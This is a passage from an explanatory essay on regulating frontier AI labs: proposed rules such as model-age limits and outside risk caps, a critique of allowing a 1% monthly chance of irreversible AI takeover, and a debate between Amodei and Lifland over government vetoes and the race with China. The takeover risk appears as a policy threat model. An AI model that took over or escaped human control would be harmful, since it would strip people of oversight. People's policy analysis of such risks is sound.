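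| Let labs use only older models for AI research, perhaps those at least nine months old | Auditors would have to decide which work counts as AI research |
| Set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors estimate | It depends on their judgement, which companies or a hostile government could influence |

The last rule sounds the most sensible, because it would slow labs only when slowing them reduced risk. But the group's example allows each lab an alarming 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If three labs ran this risk independently, the combined chance would reach about 40% in seventeen months (1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40). The group chose a figure this high because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China. Also, nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point. The group has since argued against relying on risk assessments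 for now, and prefers caps on the computing that labs use for AI research.

Officials might use a government veto to punish a company they disliked, and Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers a government veto to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. His preference seems right, provided a company can challenge a decision in public.

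The hardest objection is that an American law would not bind Chinese labs. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

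The two men disagree mostly about how much time safety needs. If a few extra months would be enough, a domestic law might provide them, and weaker American models would give Chinese labs less to copy. If safety needs years, a law that binds only American labs would have the same problem as the lab that was three months ahead.
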